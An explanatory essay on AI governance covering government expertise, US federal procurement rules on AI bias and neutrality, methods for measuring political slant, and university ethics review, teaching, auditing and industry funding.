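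Britain recruited technical experts before deciding what legal powers they should have. In 2023 it founded a national AI institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and hired researchers from leading AI companies and universities to test models for dangerous abilities. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. But the institute began without legal power to demand access or block a release, so it depended on the companies' cooperation. The EU, by contrast, has strong powers and has had to recruit the experts to use them. A regulator needs both powers and experts, but Britain's approach let its staff learn from real models while the law was still unsettled.

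The United States shows how quickly a government can lose this expertise. President Biden ordered a hiring drive in October 2023, and by the White House's count it had brought in more than 250 AI specialists a year later, though some were there to help agencies use AI rather than oversee it. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of recently hired federal workers, including some of the new AI specialists. Recent hires had less job protection than longer-serving staff. That December the administration announced a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly for two-year terms.

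Two years is enough time to build a useful tool, but an investigation into a large company can easily take longer. A regulator enforcing a rule on discrimination needs some staff who will stay until the case reaches court. Longer contracts and better pay would help, as would joint posts with universities, which could let specialists continue their research while working for the regulator.

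## What can governments change through what they buy?

A public body can influence a product it pays for by writing conditions into the contract and buying elsewhere if the supplier refuses them. It doesn't need an AI law or a team of investigators to do this. **Procurement** means the buying of goods and services by public bodies, and the conditions they attach. US presidents have relied on it heavily because Congress has passed few laws on AI. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both used it, with very different conditions.

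### How a purchasing condition works

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit. It can influence the product at five points:

1. The city decides who may bid. It might exclude suppliers that store residents' data abroad.
2. Bidders hand over documents that explain how they trained and tested the model and which uses they forbid.
3. City staff put the same questions to each product and compare the answers.
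4. After the launch, staff and residents report bad answers, and the supplier tells the city about changes to the model.
5. If the supplier won't fix a problem, the city suspends the chatbot or ends the contract.

The earlier steps depend on the last one, because a supplier has little reason to comply if it knows the city has no other way to answer residents' questions.

A president or mayor can usually change purchasing rules without a vote, so these rules can move faster than laws, but a successor can cancel them just as quickly. Trump signed an order on AI bias in July 2025, and agencies had to update their purchasing policies to match by March 2026, less than eight months later. The EU's first harmonised AI standard took more than three years.

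A condition also covers only what the government buys. The supplier can often meet it with a special version, sometimes just by changing the system prompt. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material, while the public continued to use the ordinary Claude models.

A supplier will change its product for everyone if that costs less than keeping two versions. Suppose a separate government version costs $5 million a year to test and maintain, while the supplier would lose $2 million in other sales by making the change for everyone. It should then sell one version, but if it would lose $20 million in other sales, it should keep two.

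Agencies can pay very little for AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other federal agencies to use, was offering Claude for $1 per user in September 2026, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). At that price, the government's bargaining power comes mainly from what suppliers hope to sell it later.

### The AI Bill of Rights and its replacement

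In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, and they should not discriminate. People should have control over data about them, know when a system affects them and why, and be able to turn to a human instead. The Blueprint had no legal force, so neither agencies nor companies had to follow it.

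In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and operations, issued memorandum M-24-10, which covered AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as software that screens benefit claims. Agencies had until December 2024 to assess the effects of these systems and test them in realistic conditions. Where a system affected rights, they also had to look for unfair differences between groups, tell people about decisions against them and offer human review where practicable. An agency that couldn't meet the requirements had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

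A second memorandum, M-24-18, told agencies how to get the information and commitments they needed from suppliers. It applied to invitations to bid from 23 March 2025, but Trump's OMB replaced it on 3 April, so it can hardly have affected any contracts.

The new memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, directed agencies to adopt AI faster, favour American products and avoid depending on one supplier. They dropped most of the language about equity and algorithmic discrimination. But they kept much of Biden's approach under a new name, still requiring agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them, monitor them, keep humans in charge and give people a way to appeal.

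### The order on "woke AI" and memorandum M-26-04

Trump's order of 23 July 2025, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, criticised an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and Vikings. Google had apologised for such errors by its Gemini model in early 2024 and stopped it from generating images of people for several months. The order went much further than historical accuracy, calling "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) a threat to reliable AI and listing unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it objected to.

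Agencies could now buy only language models that followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". OMB's director explained how to apply these principles in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), better known as M-26-04.

- **Truth-seeking** means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
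- **Ideological neutrality** means that a model doesn't slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order named DEI as an example of a dogma, but the memorandum's version of the principle leaves it out. That makes the principle easier for Trump's opponents to accept, but gives suppliers less idea of what to avoid.

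Every supplier must provide its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. Large developers already publish most of this, so they can easily meet the minimum, and it reveals little about how a model behaves. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests and details of any changes a supplier made to comply with foreign regulations. A company that adjusted a model to meet Europe's rules on discrimination might have to explain the change to an American agency.

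The memorandum leaves agencies some discretion. Vought notes that neutrality will probably matter less than truthfulness in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. He also tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where possible. The rules don't bind national security systems, and agencies need only do their own checks on models they get under free open-source licences.

New contracts had to include the principles from the start. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending a contract. By 11 March 2026 each agency also needed a process for its staff to report violations. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

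### GSA's contract clause

GSA spent much of 2026 turning these principles into contract language. Its March draft worried small sellers in particular. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI provider complied with every part of the clause, even though it couldn't negotiate the terms for using that provider's model.

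GSA published a softer draft of the rule in June and received more than 75 comments. The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and a group representing contractors said they "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Some companies warned they might sell to the government through other channels.

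The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The table draws on Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* for the June draft and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) for both versions.

| | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | No partisan or ideological judgments built into the model | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
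| Government tests | Unannounced, using benchmarks it need not reveal in advance | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's share of the cost of removing the model after termination for cause | Up to a limit set by the contracting officer | Up to 25% of the affected order |

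The clause also requires suppliers to report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. This is useful because a developer can update a model long after an agency has tested it. The limit on the costs an agency can recover makes termination a weak threat for cheap products. If an agency bought 10,000 licences at $1 each, it could recover at most $2,500, far less than the cost of moving 10,000 people to another system.

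GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", an instruction that its buyers must follow in place of the published regulation (GSA, 2026). This brought the clause into force before the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comments. The softer wording doesn't entirely release suppliers from the Unbiased AI Principles, because M-26-04 still applies and agencies can ask for documents about those principles.

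### Can a supplier still forbid some uses?

AI companies forbid some lawful uses of their models. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Hayes, Shirley and Timm, lawyers at Burr & Forman, the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and directed agencies to stop using its technology within six months. The General Services Administration still offered Claude that September.

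The March draft of GSA's contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given agencies a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. The June draft dropped the licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

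The final clause overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, within limits, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Neither that summary nor FedScoop's report mentions the licence being restored. If the clause still omits it, a supplier's ban on mass surveillance probably doesn't conflict with the clause and so remains in force. An agency can still ask for permission for every lawful use in its own contract, as the Pentagon did.

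The Pentagon's side has a serious argument that it isn't legitimate for a company to veto a government's lawful decisions, because voters can remove the government but not the company. Anthropic's supporters can answer that surveillance law predates AI models like Anthropic's, and that a company may decline to sell a service it thinks unsafe. An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. Telling other agencies to stop buying from that supplier goes further, because it turns a disagreement over one contract into a penalty.

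### Are these public values or party values?

Biden and Trump each presented their conditions as protection for the whole public. Both sets of conditions have mixed results on the four tests for a public value: wide agreement, survival under another party, an open procedure and a way to challenge the result.

Biden's principles started from values with very wide support in Bozeman's survey, such as privacy and equal access to civil rights, but people who agree that discrimination is wrong may not agree on how to measure it. Supporters of the 2024 guidance can argue that checking for unequal results is an established part of American law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that an employer may not use a test that excludes far more Black applicants than white ones unless the test relates to the job. Critics answer that unequal results often have innocent causes, and that a supplier under pressure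 to reduce them may start treating individuals differently by race or sex.

Truthfulness and political neutrality would probably be as popular as privacy. Trump's supporters can point out that AI did produce the false images, and that taxpayers of every party pay for federal software. His critics object to the order's list of suspect ideas. Americans are divided over whether systemic racism exists, so a rule that treats the concept as a distortion takes a side. Even the final contract clause leaves room for this dispute. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people".

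Some of the rules have survived a change of party. In December 2020, Trump's first administration issued an order that called for accurate, understandable and accountable AI in government. Biden kept it, and M-26-04 builds on it. Trump kept human oversight and appeals from Biden's guidance but dropped the language on equity. The neutrality principle hasn't yet been through a change of party, and M-26-04 will expire before the next presidential election unless OMB extends it.

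OMB published a draft of M-24-10 and took comments before finishing it, but it doesn't appear to have done the same for M-26-04. GSA took two rounds of comments on its clause and then changed it substantially. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the Unbiased AI Principles.

Biden's guidance gave more help to people harmed by AI. They could ask for human review, although agencies could waive the requirement to provide it and the memorandum created no right to sue. M-26-04 lets government staff report a biased answer but offers nothing specific to members of the public who receive one. Appeals under M-25-21 cover only high-impact systems. Suppliers have a better remedy than staff or the public because they can take a contract dispute to an independent board or court.

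Accuracy, honesty about uncertainty, privacy and human review therefore have a good claim to be public values, but equal outcomes for every group and a ban on "ideological" content don't yet. GSA moved its clause closer to the values people share, though it kept the test for unsolicited ideological content. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the final version has less potential for "political weaponization", but that an official could still use it to pressure a supplier.

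### How could an agency measure neutrality?

Suppose an agency asks a model, "Are voter ID laws racist?" Many US states require people to show identification before they vote. Here are three possible answers:

- **Answer A** says no, and cites a large 2021 study by the economists Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons, who found that strict ID laws did not significantly reduce turnout in any racial group.
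- **Answer B** says that they can be, because Black citizens are less likely than white citizens to have a current photo ID.
- **Answer C** gives both facts and explains that some people call a law racist only if its authors meant to discriminate, while others look at whom it burdens.

A fact-checker might approve both A and B because their evidence is accurate, but each leaves out something the other side considers essential. Answer C looks more neutral, but someone who thinks turnout settles the question could say it exaggerates the case against the laws, and someone who cares about the burden on each voter could say it makes a real harm sound like a dispute over wording.

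M-26-04 suggests testing models with pairs of prompts on political topics. An agency could ask for one essay in favour of voter ID laws and another against them, then compare the length, quality and number of warnings. This would catch a model that writes one essay as asked but lectures the user about the other. Anthropic used paired prompts to test Claude's even-handedness, with one of its own models as the main judge.

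Testing a model with paired requests, one for each side of a question, doesn't work for every subject. A model that wrote equally convincing essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would pass the test but mislead readers. Somebody has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides, and a government could change the results a lot by changing which questions are included.

An average can also hide bias. If raters score answers from −3 for a strong left-wing slant to +3 for a strong right-wing slant, a model that scores −2 on half the questions and +2 on the other half averages zero, the same as a model that scores zero every time. The agency should therefore also average the size of the slant regardless of direction, which gives 2 for the first model and 0 for the second.

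The choice of raters matters too. An agency could recruit people from both main parties, along with independents, and ask whether each answer is fair. Here are invented results for two answers, leaving out the independents for simplicity:

| | Democrats who call it fair | Republicans who call it fair | Average | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 88% | 46% | 67% | 46% |
| Answer 2 | 66% | 62% | 64% | 62% |

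Answer 1 has the better average, but most Republicans reject it. An agency that wants an answer both sides accept should compare each answer's lower figure and choose Answer 2. If 100 people from each party rated each answer, the margin of error for the 16-point gap would be about 14 points, so a smaller panel might not detect it.

Raters can all agree on something false, so specialists should check the facts separately. The agency should also publish its method, its list of topics and some sample questions. Suppliers need this information to fix failures, and the public needs it to tell whether the test measures bias or loyalty. Keeping the remaining questions secret stops suppliers from training a model to pass, as GSA presumably intended with the undisclosed benchmarks in its June draft.

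### Amsterdam's standard terms

Amsterdam has used contracts to help residents understand decisions that involve software. By 2020 the city had drawn up standard terms for buying algorithmic systems. A supplier must disclose the main choices and assumptions behind its system and help the city explain a particular result to the person it affects. Auditors can examine the technical details in confidence, which protects trade secrets. The European Commission later supported model contract clauses for AI that built on Amsterdam's.

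Officials can apply these terms without deciding which ideas are ideological, so a new party in city hall has less reason to replace them. The terms are also easier to check, because an official can pick 20 decisions and see whether the supplier can explain each one. But a supplier can accurately explain an unfair rule. The terms also suit language models less well than software that ranks applications, because a language model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. Amsterdam has fewer than a million residents and can't dictate terms to a global company by itself, but sharing its clauses with other cities gives suppliers a reason to design for all of them at once.

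### Have purchasing conditions changed any products?

The clearest American example of a purchasing rule that helped change a market is President Bill Clinton's 1993 order that agencies buy computers meeting the new Energy Star standard, which required a machine to use little power when idle. Manufacturers soon adopted the standard for ordinary customers as well. The order was only part of the reason, because the label already existed and the change was cheap. It also helped that anyone could check the result with a power meter and that few customers wanted a computer that wasted electricity.

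There is much less evidence for AI. No published study seems to show that M-26-04 or Amsterdam's terms changed how a commercial model answers the public. Claude Gov shows that a company will adapt a model for government customers, but the change stayed in the government version. Anthropic's work on even-handedness is not good evidence that the 2025 order changed models, since the company says it has trained Claude for this since early 2024. Suppliers have visibly changed GSA's clause, but its effect on their models has so far been less visible.

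A university could look for the clause's effect without the government's help. Each month, it could ask the same political questions of models from companies that sell to federal agencies and models from companies that don't. If only the first group's answers changed after October 2026, the clause would be a plausible cause. Researchers with access to the government versions could then check whether suppliers had made the same change for everyone.

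## What can universities do through their own research and teaching?

A university can influence AI without building a model or passing a law. It can set conditions on its own research grants, put ethicists in its laboratories, decide what its students must learn, and have its researchers test products that companies have already released. All of this costs little compared with training a model, but it's hard to establish how much of it affects AI outside the campus.

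### Reviewing research for harm to society

Universities already have ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States. They exist largely because of medical scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out principles for protecting research participants, and federal rules turned those principles into requirements. A board therefore asks whether participants have consented and whether the study could hurt them.

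If a team wants to train a program on public recordings to detect stress in people's voices, the ethics review board may decide it has nothing to review because nobody takes part in an experiment. Yet employers could later use the program to monitor staff. Federal guidance says a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" in the research. This limit probably keeps some boards from blocking research because they dislike its possible consequences, but it also means that much AI research gets no ethical review.

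Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill that gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works. The university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which funds AI research, doesn't release a grant until the researchers have completed these steps:

1. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also explain how the design will reduce those risks.
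2. The institute picks the proposals it wants to fund on their merits.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each one, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and asks some teams to respond.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute takes the final decision.

Applicants have to include a plan because some early ones named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

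One team proposed an AI tutor. The panel noticed that a program rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on students likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out, who are often poorer. The panel also asked whether schools would use the tutor to replace teachers. The team agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity throughout the project.

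The panel got a weaker commitment from a team working on sensors that detect stress at work. The panel had asked what design features would stop employers or repressive governments from using the sensors for surveillance. After a meeting, the researchers promised to explain the privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although employers could buy and use the sensors without reading the papers.

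In its first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked all six large teams and ten of the small ones to respond to its comments, and it eventually supported all 41 proposals. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had missed, but they suggested specific ways to reduce risks much less often. Several researchers wanted more help with reducing risks. One said the hard part was judging how important a particular concern was.

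Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their design. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't answer, the share would be about 38%. Interviews with 16 researchers suggest smaller effects so far. Only four could name a concrete change, though one of them was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six others said it was too early to tell. There was no comparison group, and a few people had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review.

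Making the review compulsory seems to matter. Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked to respond would repeat it only if they had to.

By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The most common risks were bias, in 80% of projects, and deliberate misuse, in 61%. One team was building a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that somebody could use it to design poisons. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the panel, which developed a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine.

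The review is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* requires a one-page ethics statement from every applicant and lists the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has supported the review's expansion, according to CASBS, the Stanford research centre that helps coordinate it.

The largest opportunity for expansion is the National Science Foundation, which funds research across the United States. A 2022 law calls for it to consider ethical and social issues when assessing grant proposals, and in 2024 it asked for advice on the risks involved, according to the American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2024). The Stanford team pointed out that applicants must already describe how their work could benefit society, so the foundation could ask them to describe possible harms too. Reviewers would need more time, and the foundation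 would have to recruit some with different expertise.

### Why the timing of a review matters

Big AI conferences also check research ethics, but only once a paper exists. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied what authors do after a reviewer raises an ethical concern and the conference rejects the paper or the authors withdraw it. They followed 446 such papers from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, to a later public version:

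| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 |
| Research procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 |
| Methods, such as data or tests | 5 |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 |

In 83% of cases, the research itself stayed the same. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after their papers were rejected. One author called peer review "really about an editorial process". The figures leave out projects that authors abandoned because of a concern, so they may understate the effect of these reviews. But by the time a reviewer objects, the team has usually collected the data and run the experiments, so changes are difficult.

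That is a good argument for reviewing a project before funding it. It doesn't prove that Stanford's review works better, because Nishi and colleagues compared versions of papers, while Bernstein and colleagues relied mostly on what researchers reported about themselves. Stanford could run a similar comparison by checking each team's promises against what it built. The organisers already planned to look at every project again each year.

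A panel of professors can notice when a project involves a public value, but it can't decide on the public's behalf how much surveillance or inequality is acceptable. The Stanford panel drew on fields from anthropology to medicine but had no representatives of the communities the research might affect, which its organisers acknowledged as a limitation. Its members also disagreed about how forcefully to object.

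### Ethicists and social scientists inside technical teams

Grant review takes place before researchers make most of their detailed decisions. Months later, an engineer may choose a cheaper dataset or drop a test without considering the ethics. One response is socio-technical integration research, in which a social scientist or humanities scholar joins a laboratory and discusses such decisions as they come up.

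*Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* describes a typical schedule. The visiting scholar interviewed each of five early-career researchers, worked through 12 weekly exercises with them about their decisions, then interviewed them again. In each exercise, the scholar usually asks what the researcher is deciding, what considerations matter, what the alternatives are and what each might lead to.

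The aim is to make researchers aware of social considerations that already affect their work, so that they can take them into account deliberately. For example, an engineer might choose the cheapest collection of medical images, notice during a weekly exercise that it includes few patients over 70, and decide to pay for more images of older patients. Engineering students who used the method made similar decisions when planning internet access, considering how to distribute connections fairly and how to teach people to find and use information online.

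*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies in many kinds of laboratory have recorded changes in what researchers consider and do. Most of this evidence comes from close observation of a few people. The scholar who asks the questions often also judges whether the answers made a difference, and a researcher might have made the same changes anyway. A stronger study would give some teams a visiting scholar and others an extra technical colleague, then have outsiders compare the teams' designs.

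In health care, *Embedded Ethics in Practice* recommends that ethicists and social scientists attend an AI team's regular meetings and work in the same place where possible. They can then hear about a problem before anyone has written it up as an ethical issue. This takes a lot of their time and requires engineers who are willing to listen.

Lange and colleagues studied that second difficulty in more than 70 ethics workshops with engineering teams at Google between 2019 and 2025. They list 24 ways a workshop can fail. For instance, engineers may think the material is irrelevant to their product, or dismiss a facilitator who doesn't understand the technology. Junior staff may keep quiet in front of senior colleagues. The teams took part voluntarily and nobody formally measured the outcomes, so the list is more useful for planning a workshop than for judging whether workshops improve products.

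Computer scientists are doing more of the research on AI's social effects without partners from other fields, according to *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025). Universities could encourage collaboration across fields by counting it towards promotion, since a philosopher who spends a year improving someone else's software may have few publications to show for it.

### Teaching ethics in computer science courses

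Engineering students tend to become less concerned about public welfare as their education goes on, according to 2014 research by the sociologist Erin Cech. A separate ethics course may not help much if students treat it as unrelated to their real work. In a programme that began at Harvard, philosophers help teach ethics within ordinary computer science courses. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) explains that students learn to recognise ethical questions as they learn to write algorithms and design systems. In a machine learning class, students could build a program that ranks job applicants and then decide which measure of fairness it should meet.

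In 2023 Matthew Kopec and colleagues published a study of a similar programme at Northeastern University in Boston. They found that the classes had a positive effect on students' moral attitudes, and that students felt better prepared for ethical problems they might face in their careers. The results are for students at the end of a module, so they don't show whether the effect lasted a year, whether the students were in fact better prepared, or whether any of them later wrote different software.

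*Artificial Intelligence, Social Responsibility, and the Roles of the University*, published in Communications of the ACM, noted that there had been little empirical research on teaching computing ethics and that educators had not agreed on what students should learn. A university with several sections of the same course could test whether ethics teaching changes behaviour by adding ethics classes to randomly chosen sections. A year later, it could give all the students a programming task with a hidden problem, such as medical data with hardly any women in it, and count how many in each group raised the problem unprompted.

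Even if courses have a lasting effect on graduates, they might not change what the graduates' employers build. Lange and colleagues cite research in which engineers asked about ethical concerns often left them to managers or the legal system. Courses could also cover how and with whom to raise a concern at work, and what legal protection whistleblowers have.

### Auditing AI products

Universities can reach companies directly by auditing their products. An auditor decides what a public value such as equal treatment requires of a system, then prepares test cases that differ in one important respect and compares the results. If the product is on sale, the auditor usually doesn't need the company's help.

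The best-known example is *Gender Shades*, published in 2018 by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research. They tested three companies' programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Existing collections of photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so they assembled a more balanced set showing 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

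Later that year, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies' updated programs, along with two from companies that the first audit had not covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

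The three companies that had faced public criticism all improved, and the other two, Amazon and Kairos, did worse than any of them. Without earlier figures for those two, the comparison doesn't prove that the audit caused the improvement, but it's among the best evidence that a university can change a commercial product by testing it. A more accurate program can still do harm. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a government could use perfectly unbiased facial recognition to track down dissidents.

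The effect of a more recent audit is harder to trace. In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford had about 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, thought most models leaned left. They judged the answers less slanted when the researchers told the models to be neutral. OpenAI published its own test of political bias that October, but President Trump's order on "woke AI" had come out in July, so the company had other reasons to act.

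These audits may differ mainly in how easily people can agree on the right answer. Amazon disputed the second audit's method, but nobody argued that it was acceptable to misidentify a third of darker-skinned women. With political questions, a company can also dispute what counts as a slanted answer. An audit has little effect on a regulator that wants the exposed behaviour. Chinese officials, for example, are unlikely to punish a company for the political refusals that Pan and Xu documented.

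Auditing doesn't fit well with academic careers. Models change every few months, so auditors need to repeat the same tests, but journals prefer new findings. Communications of the ACM recommends that universities give academics credit in promotion decisions for work such as helping regulators with audits. Universities could also run permanent testing centres with technical staff whose jobs don't depend on publishing.

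### Rules on AI written by students

Universities also have to decide how their students and staff may use AI. They often write the rules without consulting students, who then have to guess what is allowed. People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* reports that six universities tried letting students help. The American University in Bulgaria led the project. BISLA, a small liberal arts college in Bratislava, also took part, and its *AI AWARE UNIVERSITIES* lists the other four as Bard College Berlin, Central European University, European Humanities University and LCC International University.

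At BISLA, students and staff spent December to March learning about AI through workshops, short courses and visits before deliberating on guidelines. The process resembles a small citizens' assembly, except that the guidelines apply to everyone who takes part. *ETHICAL USE OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* reports that one intended outcome is a policy agreed on by students, staff and faculty, and that the college is already using the method for other policies. The paper doesn't set out the rules, so it's better evidence that such a process can work than that it produces good rules.

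AMICAL, a consortium of American-style universities outside the United States, reports that student-led workshops at two of its universities led to policy discussions and agreements supporting responsible AI use. The organisers also had to deal with conflicting interests and unequal power, as can be expected when students may be negotiating with the people who grade them.

Clearer evidence of adoption comes from two university classes that tested a system called PolicyCraft. Students proposed rules on using generative AI and discussed them using concrete cases. For example, the case of a student who uses a chatbot to correct grammar could show that a rule against letting AI "do the work" is ambiguous. *PolicyCraft* (2024) reports that the resulting policies had more support and consensus among the students than those developed with a system that didn't guide them to use cases. Instructors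 and students then refined the policies, which became official rules for the courses.

These rules cover how students use AI and don't affect how a model behaves. A university could go further by using the same method when it buys an AI system. For example, students could discuss whether a campus chatbot may keep records of conversations about mental health, and the university could put their answer in the contract.

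### Do these methods reach companies?

Sceptics can reasonably object that most of this work happens in the wrong place, because companies build nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026) reports that the 29 research teams that won Stanford's small grants in April 2026 shared $2.17 million, or about $75,000 per team. Even if Stanford reviewed all of these projects perfectly, commercial chatbots might not change.

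Defenders reply that universities develop methods that companies can use and train the people who later build commercial systems. The Google workshops support the point about methods, since they draw on academic work in ethics, and Benjamin Lange, who led the study of them, is a philosopher at a university in Munich. But Google could stop holding them at any time. The claim about training is plausible but harder to support, because a survey at the end of a course is weak evidence of how graduates will decide ten years later under pressure to release a product.

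Universities also take ideas from companies. Microsoft Research set up an ethics review programme in 2013 and Google DeepMind a review committee in 2019, according to *Human participants in AI research* (2023). Stanford's review came a year after DeepMind's, and its founders say they took inspiration from Microsoft's. Few companies have anything similar. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could require ethics review before a project can hire staff or interns, just as Stanford requires it for funding. Requiring review for access to computing power would probably be more effective today, because no team can train a large model without it.

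Some AI models designed for biological research could help people make viruses more dangerous. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers should weigh the risks and benefits of such a model before anyone develops it, and that this is realistic because academics build most AI models for biological research. If universities and research funders made this review a condition of their grants, they could reach much of the field without needing companies to cooperate.

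## How independent are universities and public agencies?

An audit is of little use if the auditor can't risk publishing an unfavorable result. Many academics who test AI products or advise governments about them get money from the companies that make those products. Their universities increasingly rely on the same companies for software that staff and students use every day. Public institutes can avoid both ties, but a minister can still change what they study.

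### Company money and company jobs

In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla published *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compared big technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies had paid for research partly to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking kills. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), the project found that 59% of articles on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. A financial tie doesn't mean that the company paid for the article.

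In Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, Nur Ahmed and Neil Thompson summarise a 2023 *Science* article they wrote with Muntasir Wahed. It found that companies recruited nearly 70% of people with AI doctorates in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Between 2000 and 2020, the share of papers at ten leading conferences with a co-author from industry rose from 22% to 38%. Ahmed and Thompson disclose that their own project at MIT receives grants from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture. The grants are no reason to doubt the figures, but they suggest that AI researchers without such ties are hard to find.

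More recent studies reach different totals because they count different things. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) counts a paper if any author lists a company as an employer. Bosten and Kleinberg searched author affiliations in the main archive of research on language processing for company names and abbreviations such as "GmbH". Of 58,687 papers, 27.65% had at least one company author, and in 2024 the share was more than one in three. About nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had authors with no company affiliation.

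Gnewuch and Ruas instead looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. The share of papers with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. These figures are minimums, since a paper by a company's own staff may have no grant to acknowledge, and authors may not mention free computing time. Still, by this measure, public and non-profit bodies fund far more AI research than companies do.

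Company-funded papers get more attention. Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12% of them as highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may be because companies choose strong teams, or because their computing power makes more impressive results possible.

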